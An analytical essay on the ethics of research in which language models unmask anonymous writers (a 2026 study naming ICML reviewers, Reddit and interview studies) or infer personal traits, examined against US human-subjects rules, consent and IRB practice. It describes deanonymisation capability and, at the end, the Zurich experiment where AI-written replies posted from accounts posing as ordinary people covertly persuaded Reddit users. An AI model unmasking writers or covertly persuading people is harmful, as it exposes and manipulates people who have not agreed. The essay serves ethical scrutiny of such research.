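Scientific conferences usually hide reviewers' names from authors so that reviewers can criticize a paper without fear of retaliation. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could identify reviewers anyway. The preprint, dated December 1, 2026, comes mainly from the University of Maryland and Simon Fraser University. The models received one text at a time, with no web access and no list of possible authors, so they had to rely on what they had learned about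 people's writing in training.

The largest of six collections held 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had been public. Hal Daumé III, one of the study's authors, had been the program co-chair, and the conference's records supplied the correct answers.

Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model in the test, named the right reviewer for 55.5% of the reviews, or 50.2% if names must match exactly, including initials and middle names. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached 48.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 37.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 22.3% and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.4%.

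Accuracy varied widely from person to person. Desai and colleagues asked each model to rate its familiarity with a person's name. Fable 5.2 identified none of the reviews by people it rated as unknown and 76% of those by people it rated as very familiar. The pattern was similar on Reddit, where the model named the account behind 31% of recent comments overall, but 2% for accounts with no activity in that community over the previous year and 69% for those with more than 500 posts and comments.

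The models' stated confidence also helped show which answers to trust. On the public texts in the study, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it stated a confidence of at least 25%. Having another model rewrite a text partly disguised the author. On a smaller set of private reviews, rewriting cut the accuracy of Opus 5.5 from 41% to about 16%, but on research papers it made little difference.

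The University of Maryland's IRB reviewed the study and approved Daumé's analysis of the ICML reviews. He ran every experiment on the reviews himself, so his co-authors never saw them. As program co-chair, he already had access to the reviewers' names, so no additional researcher learned who wrote what. The team published only totals and averages.

The authors do not say whether the 3,342 reviewers consented or whether anyone asked them. By contrast, four of the authors and two doctoral students volunteered their own reviews, 398 in total, for the study's other private collection.

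Most of the models run on companies' computers. Daumé sent them the text of each ICML review without names, email addresses or identifiers, and kept the key that linked reviews to reviewers. According to the ethics statement, the services' terms exclude such data from model training, and DeepSeek's model ran only on hosts that keep no data.

Removing names, a reasonable protection in most research on confidential text, was weaker here because the study found that the text was often enough to identify the writer. The models' replies also contained names, and Fable 5.2's were right more than half the time. Outside companies therefore processed confidential reviews together with many correct guesses at who had written them, though they never received the key. The researchers also used Google Search to check factual claims in the models' explanations of their guesses for 2,000 of the reviews.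 The ethics statement does not discuss that step.

*What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (Weinberg, 2026), an article on a news site for philosophers, quotes an earlier version of the preprint, in which the private reviews came from only six writers. Fable 5.2 had identified the writers of 56% of these reviews. Adding the confidential collection of more than 15,000 reviews hardly changed the headline figure, but it showed that the result was not peculiar to those six people. Two of them were senior researchers about whom the models had learned a lot, and Opus 5.5 had identified 66% of the standard reviews by those two, compared with 23% of those by the other four. A board could reasonably think that the added evidence justified the risk of collecting confidential reviews, but the preprint does not describe how the Maryland board weighed it.

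The gap between senior and junior reviewers also affects who could be harmed. Weinberg observes that reviewers who choose to sign their reviews tend to be senior and secure, and doubts that academia would trust curious authors not to identify the others. For now the models most often identify well-known people, who are best able to withstand it. That may change, since Fable 5.2 named almost twice as many Reddit users as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier.

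Desai and colleagues told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publication. Their statement does not list Google, whose models they also tested, although one author works at Google DeepMind. It also does not mention a message to the ICML reviewers. The companies can act on such a warning. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used it through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but for only 14 when they used the developer interface directly.

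The team withheld the private reviews and every prediction about who wrote a text, but it published its prompts in a public repository. The researchers reason that anyone can type such prompts into a chatbot, and that delay would leave writers unaware of the danger without making them safer.

### The four studies side by side

| | Staab and colleagues | Li | Lermen and colleagues | Desai and colleagues |
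|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose data | 520 Reddit users | Scientists in 24 published interviews | 338 Hacker News users; larger Reddit groups; 33 interviewed scientists | 3,342 ICML reviewers; volunteers; authors of public texts |
| Source of the true answer | The researchers' own reading | Comparison with publications by hand | Users' own links; split accounts; for interviews, checks by hand | Conference records; for public texts, the author's name or username |
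| Main result | 85.5% of first guesses matched the label | 6 of 24 traced to specific works | 226 of 338 named, at 90% precision | 55.5% of 15,136 reviews attributed correctly |
| Ethics board | None mentioned | None mentioned | ETH Zurich's board approved | University of Maryland IRB approved |
| Warned before publication | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google | Anthropic | Nobody named | Anthropic, OpenAI |
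| Withheld | Labelled profiles | Identities, prompts, code | Agent and its prompts, code, processed data | Reviews and predictions |
| Released | Code, prompts, 525 synthetic examples | General description | Description of the method's stages | Prompts, overall results |

None of the four teams reports notifying the people whose data it used, although a warning would have let the Reddit users or reviewers delete old posts or write differently.

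The decision to publish or withhold a prompt depended partly on whether the data were public. The ICML reviews are secret, so publishing the prompt does not let outsiders identify those reviewers. The interview transcripts were already on the internet, so Li could withhold only the method. Whether withholding a prompt gives enough protection is a separate dispute.

As with the Stanford study, ethics approval alone shows little about how much a study exposed people. The ICML study had approval for work on thousands of confidential texts, while Li mentions no approval for a small test that traced people who may have expected anonymity.

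### Safer ways to know the true answer

The studies suggest several kinds of test data that don't put people who rely on a pseudonym at risk, but with each kind researchers can answer only a narrower question than they could with real pseudonymous accounts.

Invented profiles carry the least risk. If a researcher makes up a writer who is a 40-year-old nurse in Leeds, the correct answers are certain and describe no real person. Such profiles suit attribute inference, where the model only has to read the text. However, the comments a model writes to hint at these traits may be easier or harder to interpret than a real nurse's comments. Invented profiles work less well for re-identification. Lermen and colleagues say it is unclear how to build realistic ones. An imaginary scientist also has no publications for a web search to find.

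Self-linked accounts are real accounts whose owners have already made the connection public, but they over-represent people who do not mind being found. Split accounts avoid that bias because a researcher can split anyone's history, but two halves of one account may resemble each other more than a person's official and secret accounts do. With either method, researchers do not have to compile new private information, although they use people's posts without asking them.

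Desai and colleagues also tested models on signed writing. They removed the names from journal reviews, stories and research papers published after most of the models were released, so those models could not have memorized who wrote them. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 21% of the 1,559 journal reviews, and for 39% of those left after the researchers excluded reviews that a detector labelled as AI-written. Reviewers who know that a journal will publish their names may write differently from those who expect confidentiality, which was part of the reason to test the confidential reviews.

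Li wanted to know whether a particular set of published interviews exposed the people in it, so invented interviews or other substitutes would not have worked. Anthropic could have run the same test before releasing the interviews and checked the results against the participants' names. Lermen and colleagues recommend running this kind of test before publishing a dataset.

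## Deciding whether a study counts as human-subjects research

Two of the four language-model studies went to an ethics board, and the papers on the other two don't mention one. In the United States, an IRB must review a federally supported study only if it meets the Common Rule's definition of human-subjects research and isn't exempt. Studies of public posts often don't meet the definition or are exempt, so a university can follow the rule without ever examining whether such a study is a good idea.

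### The test in order

The definitions are in 45 CFR 46.102, which HHS's *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) reproduces, and the exemptions are in 46.104. Together they amount to a test with four steps:

1. Is the project research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge?
2. Does the investigator obtain information about a living person by intervening or interacting with that person?
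3. If not, does the investigator obtain, use, study, analyze or generate identifiable private information about a living person?
4. If the answer to step 2 or 3 is yes, does an exemption apply?

A capability demonstration nearly always counts as research because it is meant to show what a model can do in general. The definition excludes journalism and biography that focus on particular people. A reporter who used a model to unmask one blogger for an article would not be doing research under the rule, but a professor who unmasked 300 bloggers to measure the model's accuracy would be. Some testing also falls outside the definition. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advised HHS until 2025, accepted that validating an algorithm is not research if nobody intends to use it beyond the original dataset. A company that ran a re-identification model on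 its own interviews, only to decide what to redact, could argue on that basis that it was not doing research.

Intervention includes changing a person's surroundings for research purposes, and interaction includes any communication with the person. Copying old forum comments involves neither. Surveying the users to learn their true incomes would be interaction, and so would using a chatbot to draw personal details out of them. In the Stanford face study, the researchers interacted with the Mechanical Turk workers who made guesses from the photographs, and reported the workers' accuracy as a result. The workers therefore fit the definition of human subjects more clearly than the daters in the photographs.

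The answers lead to one of five outcomes.

| Outcome | What the Common Rule then requires |
|---|---|
| Not research, or no human subjects | Nothing, though a university may want its own staff to confirm the decision |
| Exempt | Keeping to the conditions of the exemption |
| Exempt after limited review | An IRB checks the protections for privacy and confidentiality, for example when a survey records names with sensitive answers |
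| Not exempt, minimal risk, and on a published list of research types | IRB approval, which one experienced member can give, and consent or a waiver of consent |
| Not exempt, all other studies | Approval by a majority at an IRB meeting, consent or a waiver, and normally a yearly review |

"Minimal risk" means the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or a routine examination. SACHRP thought most AI research on existing data would meet that standard, because data collection is now part of everyday life. The regulation does not specify who must decide that a study is exempt or has no human subjects. Universities set their own procedures, and a researcher who never contacts the IRB office may have made the decision alone.

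### When a public post is "private"

Information counts in step 3 only if it is both private and identifiable. Private information includes behaviour in settings where a person can reasonably expect not to be observed or recorded. It also includes information that someone gave for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect not to be made public, such as a medical record. A comment on an open forum seems to fit neither description.

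*No Humans Here* (Pater, Fiesler and Zimmer, 2022) presents an imaginary IRB's decision on a case close to the Pittsburgh example, in which a laboratory infers traits such as sexual orientation and health conditions from posts on a fictional neighbourhood website. The board finds that the posts were not private, because anyone could see them and the site's privacy policy made this clear. The researchers had not contacted the users and could not readily tell who they were, so the board concludes that the study had no human subjects.

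The conclusion follows from the text, but the text depends on what people can reasonably expect. A forum user may expect a few hundred strangers to read a complaint about a broken railway, but not expect software to analyze ten years of their comments together. In *Considerations for IRB Review of Research Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2022), SACHRP warned against assuming that traditional definitions of public and private still work online, where people must share once-private information to take part. It asked HHS for a more careful definition.

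Until HHS provides guidance, review boards have to decide when a website counts as private. A support group that anyone can join by entering an email address is hard to classify. A group whose moderators approve each member has a better claim to privacy, though the Common Rule does not mention either arrangement.

### When an identity is "readily" ascertained

Private information is identifiable if the investigator knows or "may readily" ascertain whose it is, or if the person's identity is associated with the information. The definition concerns what the investigator can do, so a stalker's ability to identify someone doesn't count. In Pater and colleagues' story, users of the message board 8chan take the laboratory's published dataset, connect usernames to profiles on other sites and expose many people's names. The fictional ethics board stands by its decision because such efforts go beyond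 "readily" and the researchers had neither made nor planned them.

Boards have long relied on the difficulty of identifying people from records without names. Under OHRP's guidance on coded data (2018), a researcher who receives records under code numbers might not be studying human subjects if, for example, an agreement stops the researcher from getting the key that links the codes to people. A language model can identify people without the key. When Desai and colleagues gave commercial models peer reviews without names, the best model named the right reviewer more than half the time.

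A successful re-identification study affects other people's research as well as its own subjects, because every board that treats pseudonymous posts as non-identifiable assumes that finding the writers would take unusual effort. Lermen and colleagues found writers for a few dollars per person. Still, the same studies show the assumption often holds, because the methods worked much less well on people who were little known or whose posts had little in common.

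The definition applies to each individual, so one dataset can contain some people whose identities are readily ascertainable and others whose identities are not. A researcher may have to run the attack to find out which are which, but the board makes its decision before the attack.

Benjamin Silverman, a psychiatrist who chairs IRBs at the Boston hospital system Mass General Brigham, addressed this problem at a federal workshop summarized in OHRP's *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024). He described identifiability as a continuum and warned that removing names may give boards "a false sense of security". But he doubted that researchers could obtain consent for the very large medical datasets that AI models need, and thought that the people who agreed would not represent the population. Treating all data as identifiable would therefore make it harder to assemble large,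 representative datasets, which is one reason boards have not rushed to do so.

In August 2025 the University of Washington announced that it had reinterpreted "human subject" to cover some research where AI might re-identify people. Some studies of data without names now need IRB review there. The guidance covers only projects led by medical school researchers that use the medical system's data or recruit its patients, so it would not cover the forum study.

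### The duty to re-examine identifiability

The officials who revised the Common Rule expected this problem. Section 46.102(e)(7) requires the agencies that follow the rule to consult experts, including those in re-identification, and re-examine what "identifiable private information" means. They must also assess whether any analytic techniques should count as generating such information, and put those techniques on a public list after inviting comment. Both tasks were due within a year and then at least every four years. The rule's preamble (Federal Register, 2017) named whole-genome sequencing as a likely early candidate.

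In October 2022 SACHRP called the re-examination overdue and urged the health secretary to carry it out. The agencies do not appear to have finished it or published a list since then. OHRP held workshops on privacy in 2019 and on AI in 2024, but these do not replace the formal assessment, which can change how boards must interpret the rule.

The people most likely to do this work have since lost their posts. HHS ended SACHRP on March 31, 2025, according to OHRP's *SACHRP Committee* page. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, estimated that OHRP had about 10 staff after cuts that spring, compared with about 40 when fully staffed. Molly Klote, OHRP's director, had arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to fund a new employee to study parts of the revised rule. Defino (2025) reported in *Klote’s Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to ‘Fix’ OHRP, the Common Rule* that HHS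 disrupted that effort when it dismissed Klote in July 2025, after six months in the job.

HHS may instead change the rule itself. Its plans include the wider exemptions and "clarifying terminology", but it has not said which terms it would clarify. HHS had not published a proposed text by September 20, 2026, according to *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a newsletter article critical of the plan.

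Listing a technique such as using language models to match writing samples would make it harder to call pseudonymous posts non-identifiable. This would affect studies of public posts less than studies of medical records, because researchers using public posts can rely on a separate exemption.

### Exemption 4

Exemption 4 covers secondary research, which reuses information that someone collected or created for another purpose. It has four branches, and a study needs to satisfy only one of them. Two matter for most capability demonstrations:

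- The public-data branch covers identifiable private information that is publicly available.
- The no-identifiers branch covers information that the investigator records in such a way that nobody can readily ascertain the subjects' identities. The investigator must also not contact the subjects and must not re-identify them.

The other two cover health information regulated by the federal health privacy law (HIPAA) and some research by or for federal agencies that uses the government's own records.

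HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires researchers to promise not to re-identify anyone under the no-identifiers branch of the exemption, but not under the public-data branch. A researcher who copies hospital records without names and later works out who the patients are has broken the terms of the exemption, while one who does the same with public forum posts can argue that the public-data branch allows it.

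The public-data branch is also odd because it exempts research on information that is both private and publicly available, which might include leaked medical records on an open website. SACHRP noted the ambiguity. It rarely changes the result for an ordinary public post, because the rule does not require IRB approval whether a board decides that the post is not private or that it is private but exempt.

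The no-identifiers branch is also harder to satisfy than it looks. If the Pittsburgh researcher deletes the usernames but keeps the comments word for word, anyone who pastes a sentence into a search engine may find the account. Recording only the guessed traits would solve that problem but leave the researcher unable to check the results.

SACHRP concluded that these two branches could cover much AI research but were not designed for it. It described much of this research as "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people whose data it uses. HHS labels the committee's documents advisory, so a board may cite them but does not have to follow them.

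### Whether a model's guess is "generated" information

The 2018 version of the rule added "generates" to the list of verbs in step 3. SACHRP read this as recognizing that combining datasets can identify people even when no single dataset does. On that reading, a researcher who links a pseudonymous account to a name has generated identifiable private information if the link was not already public. It is less clear whether a model's guess that a forum user has diabetes also counts.

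The definition of private information gives some support for counting an inferred trait. It uses the word "includes", so the two kinds it describes may not be the only ones. If the researcher had learned of a user's diabetes from a clinic's files, the information would clearly be private, and the user is in much the same position when a model infers it.

The definition's two descriptions of private information cover behaviour that someone observes and facts that someone provides, but an inference is neither. A careful human reader might infer the same thing from the same comments, and boards do not usually treat a reader's conclusions from public material as private. The definition also leaves unclear whether a false guess about someone's health is information about that person. Even if a board accepted the guess as private, it would still have to decide whether the username made it identifiable.

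A guess about someone's health seems to fit the definition of human-subjects research best when it is tied to an account that the researcher could easily trace, and it probably falls outside the definition when it is tied to an untraceable username. SACHRP asked whether AI lets researchers create "virtual subjects" whom they can study without following the regulations, and recommended that the health secretary consider whether identifiability is still a useful limit.

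The answer would also affect the exemption. The public-data branch exempts the use of publicly available information, and the inferred diabetes is not publicly available. Unlike the public-data branch, the branch for federal agencies mentions research that "generates identifiable private information". This could mean that the drafters did not regard generating such information as an ordinary secondary use. The evidence is weak, though, because the phrase in the federal branch introduces a condition about computer security.

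### Three studies put through the test

The results below come from applying the text of the rule to typical studies, assuming the rule covers them. They are not rulings, and a board could reasonably disagree.

| | Traits inferred from public posts | Classifier trained on a published photo set | Names recovered from redacted transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contact with the people? | No, unless the researcher surveys them | No | Not by the researcher |
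| Private? | The posts usually not; an inferred illness perhaps | Usually not, if anyone could view the photos | The published text probably not; the link to a name probably yes |
| Identifiable? | For some users | Often, since software can match faces | Yes, where the method works |
| Exemption 4? | Public-data branch, for the posts | Public-data branch | No-identifiers branch unavailable; public-data branch doubtful |
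| Likely result | No human subjects, or exempt | No human subjects, or exempt | IRB review, probably by one member |

Whether a study of public posts counts as human-subjects research depends on how the researchers learn the correct answers. Staab and colleagues labelled the Reddit profiles themselves, so they had no contact with the users. If they had sent the users a questionnaire, the users would have been human subjects. The separate exemption for surveys might then have applied, possibly with a limited review of how the team stored the answers. A study that asked users for permission to survey them would therefore receive more scrutiny than one that inferred their traits without asking.

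Researchers who use photographs sometimes argue that a study is not "about" the people pictured because it concerns faces in general. SACHRP considered this argument for images copied from websites and rejected it. The committee compared such images with blood tests used to establish a normal range, where the donors still count as people about whom the researchers have information. It thought that debating the word "about" in every case would burden boards needlessly.

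A further complication in the Stanford study is that the daters had stated on their profiles which sex they were looking for, so the classifier learned a trait they had already disclosed. It would reveal undisclosed information only about other people, when someone later ran it on those people's photographs, and no one would check whether they counted as human subjects.

Of the three studies, Li's work on the scientists' interviews has the strongest case for review. The transcripts did not include names, and the purpose of the study was to find them. Matching a name to candid remarks about colleagues reveals a connection that was not public. A board might still consider the text public and decline to review the study, because the interviewees had agreed to the release of their transcripts. If it did review the study, it would probably treat the risk as minimal and might waive consent, as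 SACHRP expected for most AI research on existing data.

The confidential ICML reviews, which did go to an IRB, are easier to classify. They were not publicly available, and they were identifiable private information because the conference's records linked them to their writers, who could expect their names to stay secret.

### Encore, Facebook and the limits of the definition

Some of the best-known disputes over the definition of human-subjects research come from internet studies that did not infer anyone's traits. In *Encore* (2015), the computer scientists Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster measured web censorship in about 170 countries using the browsers of people who did not know they were taking part. When someone visited a participating website, hidden code made their browser try to load material from a site that a government might be blocking, then reported whether it succeeded. Authorities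 in a repressive country could have thought the visitor was seeking forbidden material.

The IRBs at Georgia Tech and Princeton declined to review the project because they did not consider it human-subjects research. The team had not set out to collect information about the visitors, and the danger came from what the code made the visitors' browsers do. The code arguably manipulated the visitors' environment, which the definition counts as intervention, but step 2 still requires a study to obtain information about the visitors themselves.

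SIGCOMM, a leading conference on computer networks, published the paper with a statement from its programme committee at the top. The committee did not endorse the technique or the experiments, and argued that researchers should not expose users to an appreciable risk of substantial harm without informed consent. It said it would have rejected the paper unread if the authors had not consulted their IRBs, and noted that the boards had not flagged the work as unethical. But the boards had only declined to review it, so the committee was treating a decision about jurisdiction as partial evidence about the work's ethics.

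Whether the 2014 Facebook emotional-contagion study by Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock counted as human-subjects research depended on who held the data. For one week in January 2012, Facebook reduced the number of emotional posts that some users saw, to test whether this changed the mood of their own posts. The experiment involved 689,003 people, and the effects were very small. Changing people's news feeds for an experiment fits the definition of intervention closely, but Facebook was a private company outside the Common Rule.

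Cornell University's IRB decided that Hancock, who worked there, was not directly engaged in human research, because Facebook had run the experiment and he had seen only the results. The IRB therefore required no review. After a public outcry, the journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, printed an expression of concern. The journal's editor accepted that Facebook had no duty to follow the Common Rule but worried that the company's practices might not have matched the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out.

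A capability demonstration could be arranged the same way. For example, a messaging company could use a language model to guess customers' illnesses from their private conversations, check the guesses against its own records, and give a professor only the accuracy figures. Because the professor never obtains identifiable private information, the university may have nothing to review, even though the data are far more sensitive than forum posts.

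Pater and colleagues cite a third case, in which researchers experimented with inserting malicious code into Linux, a widely used operating system. An IRB later decided that the study fell outside its authority, but many of the volunteers who maintain Linux considered it harmful. Pater and colleagues warn that researchers tend to take "exempt" or "not human subjects research" to mean that a project has no ethical problems. In their story, a member of the laboratory gives that kind of answer when a Reddit user asks about ethics review.

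### How differently boards decide

Two boards can apply the same rules and disagree. In *Ethics Regulation in Social Computing Research* (2017), Jessica Vitak and colleagues surveyed staff at 59 IRBs at US research universities about studies that use online data. They found no consensus on what boards should review. The staff reported difficulty judging technical proposals but were confident they could manage. Pater and colleagues draw a related lesson from this research: a board may be good at spotting immediate risks to participants but lack the background to see less obvious ones.

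Discussion at the 2024 workshop suggested that AI had not made these decisions more uniform. Iris Jenkins, who directs research integrity at Virginia Tech, presented a study that removes names from identifiable records and gives the records to an AI tool. One board might accept that the study is not about any person, while another might call it exempt human-subjects research. Jenkins thought boards probably do not treat such studies consistently, though this was her impression as an experienced administrator, not a count of decisions. Kevin McKee of Google DeepMind also noted that surprisingly few AI projects with human participants go to an IRB.

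Some of the disagreement is about how boards should spend their time. Eric Mah of the University of California, San Diego, who moderated part of the workshop, worried about "mission creep" for boards that are already overloaded and may not understand the technology. A board that reads the definition broadly would review more capability demonstrations, but also many harmless studies of public posts.

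## Consent when the data are already public

If an ethics board decides that the Pittsburgh study involves human subjects and that no exemption covers it, the researcher must get consent from a thousand forum users or persuade the board to grant a waiver. Many researchers who study public posts would find both steps odd. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 analysis of studies using Reddit data, only 13.9% of which mentioned an ethics board or anything similar.

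The usual reason for not asking is that the data were already public. Spelled out, this is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The users put their comments where anyone could read them.
2. People who publish something give up any claim against others observing it.
3. A model that infers a trait from the comments is only observing them closely.
4. The researcher therefore needs no consent to infer the trait.

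A well-known dispute from 2016 involved only the first two premises, whereas a capability demonstration also needs the third. Researchers in Denmark posted a dataset on about 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid, including usernames and answers to personal questions, and told critics that the information was already public. The researchers did not need to infer the answers because the users had typed them. The Center for Open Science, which ran the repository, removed the dataset because it contained potentially identifying information about people who had not consented.

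### What the users made public

People who post on a forum open to everyone may still expect only a small audience. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed her theory of contextual integrity, first published in 2004, for cases like this. On her account, privacy depends on whether information is shared in a way that suits the setting it came from. That depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem expects the doctor to tell a nurse but not the patient's employer.

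In the Pittsburgh example, a user mentions the arm sensor to fellow swimmers, who may know which tape works best. The study sends that remark to a researcher and to the company that runs the model, to measure what can be inferred from it. Under contextual integrity, the fact that the web page is public doesn't settle whether this is acceptable. The study could still be acceptable, because the theory allows a new flow of information that serves the people in the setting better than the old norm did. Warning members that strangers can infer their illnesses might meet that condition.

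Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025), in *What's Privacy Good for?*, identify two weaknesses in Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. It deals with facts that have a plain meaning, such as a person's age, and Nissenbaum has acknowledged that it leaves out facts inferred from other data. It also relies on existing norms, so it offers little basis for objecting to a harmful practice that has become normal. If profiling by language models becomes routine, forum users may come to expect it, which would weaken their complaint under this theory.

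Some people in a typical dataset never chose to make their information public. If one comment says "my sister's insulin pump failed again", the researcher now holds information about the sister's health, though she has published nothing. Deleted posts raise a similar problem. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of hostility to AI on Reddit, drew its posts from Pushshift and Arctic Shift, two archives of the site. Such archives copy posts soon after they appear and may keep ones that the writers later delete. A researcher can check the archive against the live site and drop posts that have disappeared, which would at least respect people who changed their minds before the study began.

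### What publishing gives up

One commenter on the Retraction Watch article thought the demand for consent absurd, because the same logic would prevent anyone from studying letters to the editor. The comparison has some force, since historians quote published letters without asking anyone. But the forum user has left 300 remarks over several years rather than one signed letter. Someone who posts in a forum accepts that others will read their remarks, but not that one person will collect years of them and study them together.

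Making information public also does not mean giving up every objection to how it is later used. Gajavalli and colleagues borrow an example from the legal scholar Daniel Solove, in which a religious leader wants everyone to know about their role but does not want anyone to discriminate against them because of it.

Some online communities publish conditions for research on their posts. In June 2024 a British team published a study of how people experience a diagnosis of schizophrenia, based on anonymized posts from the Reddit community r/schizophrenia. The community's rules require researchers to get the moderators' approval. The team had not contacted the moderators, although its paper reported ethical approval. A moderator told Retraction Watch that speaking up even semi-anonymously is hard for someone who struggles with paranoia, which made the intrusion worse. After complaints, the researchers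 retracted the paper and apologized for the distress it had caused.

Another reader questioned the moderators' authority to set that condition, arguing that a group would first have to show it had the right to decide for its anonymous members. The moderators then polled the community, which kept the rule. They also added a tag that let users opt out of research, but nobody used it. Perhaps few members minded being studied, or perhaps people who fear exposure do not want a label that marks them out.

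A website's rules are weaker evidence of what its users accept than the rules of a community within it. Reddit, for example, has an agreement that lets OpenAI train models on users' posts, and a user who dislikes it can do little except leave. A researcher who follows Reddit's terms has the company's permission, but not necessarily the users'. Breaking a community's own rule is more serious, because its members posted on the understanding that the rule applied.

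### Whether inference is only observation

A researcher who uses a model to infer sensitive traits records a guess beside each account, compares it with the truth and keeps the file. A doctor on a train who notices a stranger's tremor and suspects Parkinson's disease does none of this, and few people would say the doctor needs permission to notice. Defenders of the third premise treat the two cases alike because they see the model as an attentive reader that works faster.

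A user who publicly mentions an arm sensor has chosen to disclose the sensor, but not necessarily the diabetes that AI could infer from it. Publishing could amount to accepting that inference only if the user could have foreseen it, and researchers have tested how well people foresee such inferences.

Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, surveyed 240 US adults in June and July 2025. Each participant read four short invented comments and, for each one, rated how likely it was that a language model could infer each of eight attributes, only one of which was inferable. Participants picked out the right attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. Only 8% identified the inferable attribute in all four comments.

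The researchers then revealed the answer and asked participants to rewrite each comment so that a model could no longer infer the attribute. These rewrites worked 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT's rewrites. People therefore cannot easily predict what their words reveal, and most cannot hide it even when told what to hide. If publishing counts as consent to every inference, people are consenting to inferences they cannot easily foresee.

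### What people expect and what worries them

In *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (2018), Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed 268 Twitter users. Few had known that researchers could use their public tweets, and a majority thought researchers should not do so without consent. Their answers varied with who was doing the research, how, and on what subject. The survey predates today's chatbots and covered the use of tweets, not traits that a model might infer from them.

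The more recent surveys cover inference but not research. When Wang and colleagues told participants which attribute a model could infer, 44% were at least slightly concerned about all four comments they saw, and 28% were not at all concerned about any. Those figures measure concern about typing such a comment into a chatbot. The comments were invented, so no participant saw a guess about their own life, and the practice question had already alerted participants that the survey was about privacy.

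Gajavalli and colleagues asked 400 college and university students about AI that infers personal data to predict which students will drop out or which job applicant is best. Participants expected the use of inferred demographics or personality traits to lead to stereotyping, discrimination and manipulation. They were much less likely to call such information private in itself. Women, older participants and people who were not white expressed more concern overall.

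These answers suggest that people care more about what someone does with an inference than about whether the fact was secret. This strengthens the case for a study that only counts correct guesses and weakens it for one that acts on them. A large minority don't mind, however, and another group mind every time, so a researcher with a sample of a thousand can't assume that everyone in it would consent or that everyone would refuse.

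### Reasons for not asking

A researcher can concede that publishing is not consent and still argue that asking would be impossible or pointless. One reply is that nobody can obtain consent from thousands of people. That depends on how many people the study needs. To estimate an accuracy of about 85% to within three percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence, a researcher needs about

n = 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.03² ≈ 544 people

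Staab and colleagues used 520 profiles, and survey companies routinely recruit that many participants. Re-identification studies have a better case for waiving consent, because measuring rare false matches takes very large numbers of people.

Another objection to asking for consent is that people with something to hide would refuse, which would bias the sample. This is a fair worry, but studies without consent, such as those by Staab and colleagues and by Lermen and colleagues, have biased samples too. People who know they are in an experiment may behave differently, but asking for permission to use old comments can't change what the comments say.

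Researchers also point out that they publish only aggregate results. *Anti-AI in the Wild* follows what has become common practice. An ethics board approved the study, and the researchers used account names only for aggregate statistics and paraphrased every example. These steps protect people from being identified by the paper's readers. But researchers who infer traits still have to make a guess about each person before they can report an average, and they often send that person's words to a company to make the guess.

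Finally, stalkers and hostile governments do not ask for consent, which is a good reason to test what they could do. A test on consenting people might also understate the danger if they differ from the people an attacker would choose. But this justifies studying the attack, not using any particular person as the target. The scientists whom Li traced from published interviews had agreed to the release of their words, and tracing them warned other interviewees but took away some of the scientists' own anonymity.

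### The conditions for a waiver

The Common Rule allows an ethics board to waive consent if a study meets every one of a set of conditions. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) lists the four conditions of the older rule. The version now in force adds a fifth, about identifiable data.

To waive consent, a board must find that the research involves no more than minimal risk. The main danger comes from the file that matches usernames to traits. If the researcher replaces usernames with codes, stores the key separately and leaves out support groups for abuse survivors, a board could reasonably accept the risk as minimal. Even with these safeguards, a study of sexual orientation in a country that punishes gay sex would be much harder to approve.

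It must also be impracticable to carry out the research without the waiver. The research itself must be impracticable, not just the process of asking for consent, so extra cost or a low response rate is not enough by itself. This is probably the hardest condition for an attribute-inference study to meet, because a few hundred volunteers could donate their comment histories and fill in a questionnaire. Their answers would also be more reliable than human readers' guesses. A researcher who wants to know how the method works on people who would never volunteer has a stronger case for a waiver.

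When a study uses identifiable private information, the newer condition requires the researcher to show that the work could not practicably be done with the information in a non-identifiable form. The Pittsburgh researcher can remove usernames but needs the comments word for word, and a search engine may find their source. A re-identification study meets this condition almost automatically, since it cannot measure success without knowing who people are. The condition is therefore least restrictive for the studies that expose people most directly.

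The waiver must not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare. If "rights" included the right to refuse to take part, no study could meet this condition, so it must concern something other than the lack of consent itself. It could mean rights under privacy law, or the right to have an explicit refusal respected, such as the r/schizophrenia rule. A board that waived consent despite that rule would be overriding people who had already refused.

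Whenever appropriate, researchers must also give subjects further information afterwards. In an inference study, this could mean telling a thousand strangers what a model guessed about their health, which would alarm some of them but let others delete old comments. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), in which accounts gave awards to Reddit users without their consent, argues that private messages would not work because users would not remember the event. The researchers plan to post once on a general Reddit page when the study is published. Researchers running an inference study could post in the community they sampled, though people who have left it would not see the post.

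### The University of Zurich experiment

The r/ChangeMyView experiment of 2024 and 2025 combined trait inference with covert persuasion. In this Reddit community of almost four million, users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies they find persuasive. For four months, researchers used accounts made to look like those of ordinary people to post replies written by language models, and counted the deltas.

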